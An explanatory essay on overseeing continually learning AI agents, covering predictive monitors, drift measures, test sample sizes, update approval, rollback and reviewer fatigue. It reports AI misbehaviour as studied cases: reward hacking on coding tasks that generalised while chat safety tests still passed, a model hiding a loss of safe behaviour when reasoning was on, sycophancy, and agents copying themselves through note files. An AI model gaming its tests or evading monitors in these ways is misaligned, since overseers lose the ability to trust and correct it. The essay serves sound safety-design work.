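Under one proposal, developers would put many copies of an agent through long simulated periods of work before release. Some simulated users would behave normally, and others would try to lead the agent astray. At intervals, evaluators would pause learning and test the agent's abilities, refusals and honesty. Developers would then use the records to train a *predictive monitor*, a second model that forecasts how a deployed agent's behaviour will change from its current state and upcoming inputs. If the forecast became alarming or unreliable, a circuit-breaker would pause learning or restore an earlier version.

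The forecasts could fail for two reasons. Small differences between agents may grow, as small errors do in weather forecasting, until prediction beyond a certain point is useless. Agents may also fall into bad patterns of behaviour that are hard to leave and that none of the simulated users happens to trigger. Even if 300 simulated agents all turn out well, the true share that turns out badly could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 agents among a million users. The share could be higher still if real users behave differently from the simulated ones.

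Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody knows how serious these obstacles are. They suggest measuring the obstacles in existing systems and designing new systems to stop accumulating experience before the forecasts become unreliable.

### Limits on each update

According to the essay on safety and alignment, the risks are much smaller if updates are *bounded*, so that the agent cannot move arbitrarily far from the version people tested, and *legible*, so that people can read them. A page of notes with a maximum length meets both conditions, and a manager can delete it if the agent starts to misbehave.

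Readable notes do not guarantee safe behaviour, since even accurate lessons led to the burning candle. The essay also acknowledges a disadvantage of text: an agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few files can reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights.

For agents that do change their weights, the essay suggests a little *character training*, which teaches a model the values and manner its developer wants, before each day's version goes into use. An experiment that Kaplan cites shows how this could mislead a developer. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave more widely. After further safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Daily safety training and the tests that follow it would therefore have to include the kind of work the agent does.

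The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests building models with a stable part that holds safe behaviour and a separate part that learns. In today's models the same weights serve both purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning can change the categories a rule depends on, even if the rule itself survives. For example, a model may keep its rule against deception while its idea of what counts as deception shifts.

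### Notes first, weights later

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes starting with the kind of learning that is easiest to undo. Its agent learns how one professional works, in two phases.

In the first phase, the model's weights do not change. When the professional corrects a draft, the system stores the rejected and corrected versions as a pair, and the agent looks up relevant pairs in later tasks. A correction can affect the agent's work within hours, and deleting the pair undoes it. In the second phase, once enough pairs have accumulated (Weber and Taneja do not specify how many), the system may train the model on them. Before an update takes effect, the system scores the new version on several qualities separately and rejects it if quality falls. Every update can be traced to particular human corrections or decisions.

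The agent gains authority separately for each skill. It first watches, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then prepares actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. For each promotion after the first, corrections must be rare and have become less frequent, and a person must record their approval. The system withdraws authority without approval if corrections increase or requests become too unfamiliar. This difference makes sense for the shop's agent, because restricting it unnecessarily wastes a manager's time, while promoting it too early lets it pay out mistaken refunds.

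The promotion rule requires an agent to have fewer corrections than it had three review periods earlier, so an agent that made no mistakes from the start could never qualify. More seriously, as Weber and Taneja discuss, corrections also become rare when the reviewer stops reading. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge. When requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell to 0.930, and a different way of producing answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot did not test the promotion rule or training the weights, so it provides little evidence on whether the two phases make an agent safer.

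### Measuring drift

A bound on drift needs a way to measure it. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three small models on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task they gave the model the same fixed set of prompts and compared its predictions with the original model's. Their main measure for one prompt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

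$$D = \sum_{y} p_k(y)\,\log\frac{p_k(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $y$ coming next, and $p_k(y)$ is the probability after $k$ tasks. If nothing has changed, $D$ is 0. The table shows averages over the whole set of prompts, and accuracy on the three tasks together.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after all three tasks | Divergence after all three tasks |
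|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | 3.3 |

Gemma changed the most and was the only model to end up worse than it started. But an alarm set at a divergence of 3 would also have rejected the final Qwen model, which had gained 21 points. After the first task, Gemma's divergence was 3.0 and Qwen's was 0.5, although both were about 52% accurate. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the correlation between divergence and accuracy weakened from −0.85 to −0.29. They conclude that the measure is useful for noticing change but not ready to be used for deciding when to stop or reverse an update.

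*RADE* (2026) proposes a measure that is easier for a reviewer to use. For each test request, the evaluator records whether the system answered, declined, passed the request to a person or authorised an action. The drift between two versions is the share of requests whose outcome changed. If the shop tests 1,000 requests and 40 outcomes change, the manager has 40 cases to read, some of which may be improvements. The measure misses cases where the system still answers but the answer has become wrong, so *RADE* combines it with separate scoring of correctness. It also recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh set that differs from it.

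Kaplan shows how tests of behaviour can miss a change in a model. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful, then tested how often it turned down opportunities to gain more resources or independence than its task required. With reasoning switched on, a model whose training data was 75% harmful did only 1.2 percentage points worse than one trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights did 30 points worse. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a version that passed its tests could become much less safe after a change of settings. The harmful data was included deliberately and the models were small, but testing with reasoning both on and off is an easy precaution.

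### How many tests, and against which version

Small changes in rare failures take many tests to detect. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly grants 1% of late refund requests, and the manager wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2%. By the usual standards, the test should give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should catch a real rise 80% of the time. As Kaplan explains, the difference then has to be 2.8 standard errors. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent tests for each version is

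$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

Such a test would still miss one real doubling in five. To miss only one in twenty, the manager would need about 3,850 tests per version. Rewording the same question six times doesn't count as six independent tests.

Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 tests per version, so in practice nobody would detect it. Changes this small can add up if updates are frequent. At one release every five hours, the fastest rate Cursor has reported, a company releases 144 versions in 30 days. If each one lowered the success rate by 0.1 points, a rate of 90% would fall to 75.6%. A gate that rejected any version at least two points worse than the previous one would let nearly all of them through. Compared with a fixed reference version, the loss would reach two points after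 20 releases, or just over four days, and about 3,800 tests per version would usually be enough to detect it.

Real updates would sometimes help and sometimes harm, but gradual loss has also appeared in a simulation. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing slightly worse diagnostic models. Each was worse on one of two measures, the share of sick patients detected or the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, and a little better on the other. A policy that compared each proposal only with the last approved version accepted about nine of them, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

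In a different simulation, comparing proposals only with the original also failed. The proposals improved at first, then alternately declined and improved. Versions much worse than the current one still beat the weak original, so the policy approved them and ended at about 75%. Policies that compared each proposal with every version approved so far ended at 80%. An operator should therefore compare each proposal with the last version and the best earlier versions, as well as the original.

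A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the guarantees behind those stricter policies assume that patients and data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues found that even with constant data, no automatic policy could limit errors indefinitely without becoming very slow to approve good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that an automatic procedure handle the approvals in between.

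The operator should also rerun the reference version alongside each new one instead of relying on its old scores. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. It retested a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. The model used extended thinking on 59% of the trials in June, and on all of them in a later test that used the closest setup the researchers could find.

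### One update from proposal to rollback

Put together, the proposals would take an update to the shop's agent along the following path.

1. The manager sets the rules: which conversations the agent may learn from, what earns a reward, what the agent may change without asking, and which tests every version must pass. **A person decides.**
2. The agent works and records episodes. The system learns nothing from an episode that a monitor has flagged.
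3. A possible lesson goes into the notes with a link to the episodes behind it. The agent can use a note about formatting immediately, but a note that affects money, safety or private data has to wait for approval. **A person decides.**
4. If a group of notes proves useful for several weeks, the system trains a copy of the model on the episodes behind them. The copy serves no customers.
5. A program runs the new version, the current version and the reference version on the same tests, with learning switched off. The tests cover refunds, unrelated skills, refusals and honesty. The program discards any version that misses a pass mark.
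6. A reviewer reads the cases in which the outcome changed, along with a sample of the training data, and accepts or rejects the version. **A person decides.**
7. The new version handles a small share of conversations while the old one stays ready. If failures pass the limit, the system restores the old version without waiting for anyone.
8. After a rollback, the manager traces the cause, repairs what can be repaired and chooses when learning may start again. **A person decides.**
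9. Once or twice a year, experts examine the whole series of versions and choose whether to adopt a new reference version. **A person decides.**

The lesson about quick refunds would reach the manager at step 3 because it affects money. If the manager missed it, the tests at step 5 could still catch it if someone had included late requests in them. Unlike the household agent that tested its own weights, this agent has no say in whether its update takes effect.

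### What rollback cannot undo

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability. The works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it.

Rollback is fairly simple to engineer when an agent's memory is stored as text. *ChronoMem* (2026) records every change to the memory in a log that nobody edits and saves full snapshots, so that a user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier state. EvoMem, described in *EvoArena* (2026), keeps a readable record of what changed in a memory, why it changed and which evidence prompted the change. A reviewer could use such a record to remove one bad lesson and keep the rest, which restoring an old checkpoint of a model's weights doesn't allow.

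Restoring the old version may not remove the error. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, argues that a rollback has to extend to everything derived from the bad update, including summaries, cached text, adapters built on it and other agents that copied it. The operator then has to test whether the restored system still shows the behaviour. The episodes that led to the bad update also remain on record. An old snapshot may also restore information that a customer has since asked the shop to delete.

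Restoring an earlier version of the agent does not recover refunds it has already paid to customers. Ding and colleagues distinguish restoring an agent's internal state from undoing a sequence of tasks and from repairing effects in the outside world. They note that no internal change can reverse a payment or a deletion. The same is true of a sent email, a leaked password or advice that someone has followed. The operator needs a record linking each version to its actions to find out who was affected. A person has to approve any irreversible action before the agent takes it.

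A rollback also needs a good version to return to. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT, the version it restored was also somewhat sycophantic.

### Speed and cost

A person reviewing 144 versions a month, spending half an hour on each, would need 72 hours and would probably learn little from most of them. If review takes longer than the interval between releases, the company has to release less often or stop reviewing.

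Instead of examining every version, reviewers can review the reward, the sources of data and the plan for changes, each of which affects many versions. Both tricks that Cursor's coding model learned came from the rules for its training, so a reviewer who corrected those rules would have done more good than one who examined a hundred checkpoints. Medical-device law already allows a company to make changes under an approved plan without a new review each time. The safety essay describes another option, in which a company lets an agent learn internally and releases snapshots only as fast as it can test them.

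Cautious approval policies can lower accuracy by delaying improvements. In one of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, every proposed model was much better than the one in use. Approving everything gave an average accuracy of 79.0% over the whole period, while the strictest automatic policy gave 75.3%. Both policies reached about 80% by the end, so the loss came from delay. With a diagnostic device, that delay would mean missed diagnoses.

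Cost is a greater obstacle for personal agents. Running 2,300 tests on each of a million separately trained assistants would mean 2.3 billion tests a night, and these would cover only one kind of failure. A company could avoid most of this testing by giving all users the same weights and storing personal details as notes. It could also test a random sample of users' versions, and run more thorough tests on assistants that can spend money than on those that only draft text.

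### Weights that nobody can read

Reviewers can't read a change to a model's weights the way they can read a note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery.

Reviewers can still judge an update by its training data and its effects on behaviour, just as drug regulators judge medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Neither check is enough alone, because correct examples can teach bad habits, and Kaplan's reasoning model passed behavioural tests that it should have failed.

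Measurements inside the model may help. The Oxford post suggests identifying the internal features that produce refusals and checking after each update that they are still there, though it notes that the tools for following such features through learning don't yet exist. But Kaplan used published code to measure seven traits in a model's internal activity. These measurements moved steadily as the share of harmful training data rose, even while the model's answers with reasoning switched on looked unchanged. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two small models, and the method requires access that outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

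### Approval by habit

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests its coding agent used to make before running commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

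Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with the automatic check. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. Still, a reviewer who has to approve a new version of an agent every five hours would probably develop the same habit.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. This suggests that people engage more with a few decisions about what the agent will do than with hundreds of requests to confirm a step. It doesn't prove that they read the plans carefully, since people also reject plans because they want something different. The finding supports leaving routine checks to a program and asking people to judge rewards, plans and lists of changed outcomes. Planting errors in this material would show whether reviewers are still reading it.

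### Competition

A company that reviews updates may lose customers to one that doesn't. The essay on safety and alignment describes it as somewhat unlikely that AI companies will release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, especially if readable notes are enough for most office work. But it predicts that developers of open models will release such agents. If those agents turned out to be much more capable, other companies would come under pressure to release them too.

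The strength of the pressure therefore depends partly on how much agents gain by changing their weights. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the essay, argues that truly open-ended learning, such as founding new scientific fields, could not happen through text alone. For everyday work, changing weights may have less of an advantage over keeping notes. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep notes readable, since their engineers and customers can use them to find out why an agent did something.

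Pacchiardi and colleagues expect concern for reputation to persuade some developers to adopt circuit-breakers and similar controls, and conclude that regulation will probably be needed to make the others do so. A rule that applied only to public products would leave a large gap. The researchers think companies may keep their least restricted learning agents for internal use and a few trusted partners, where customers and outside testers would have little chance of noticing drift.
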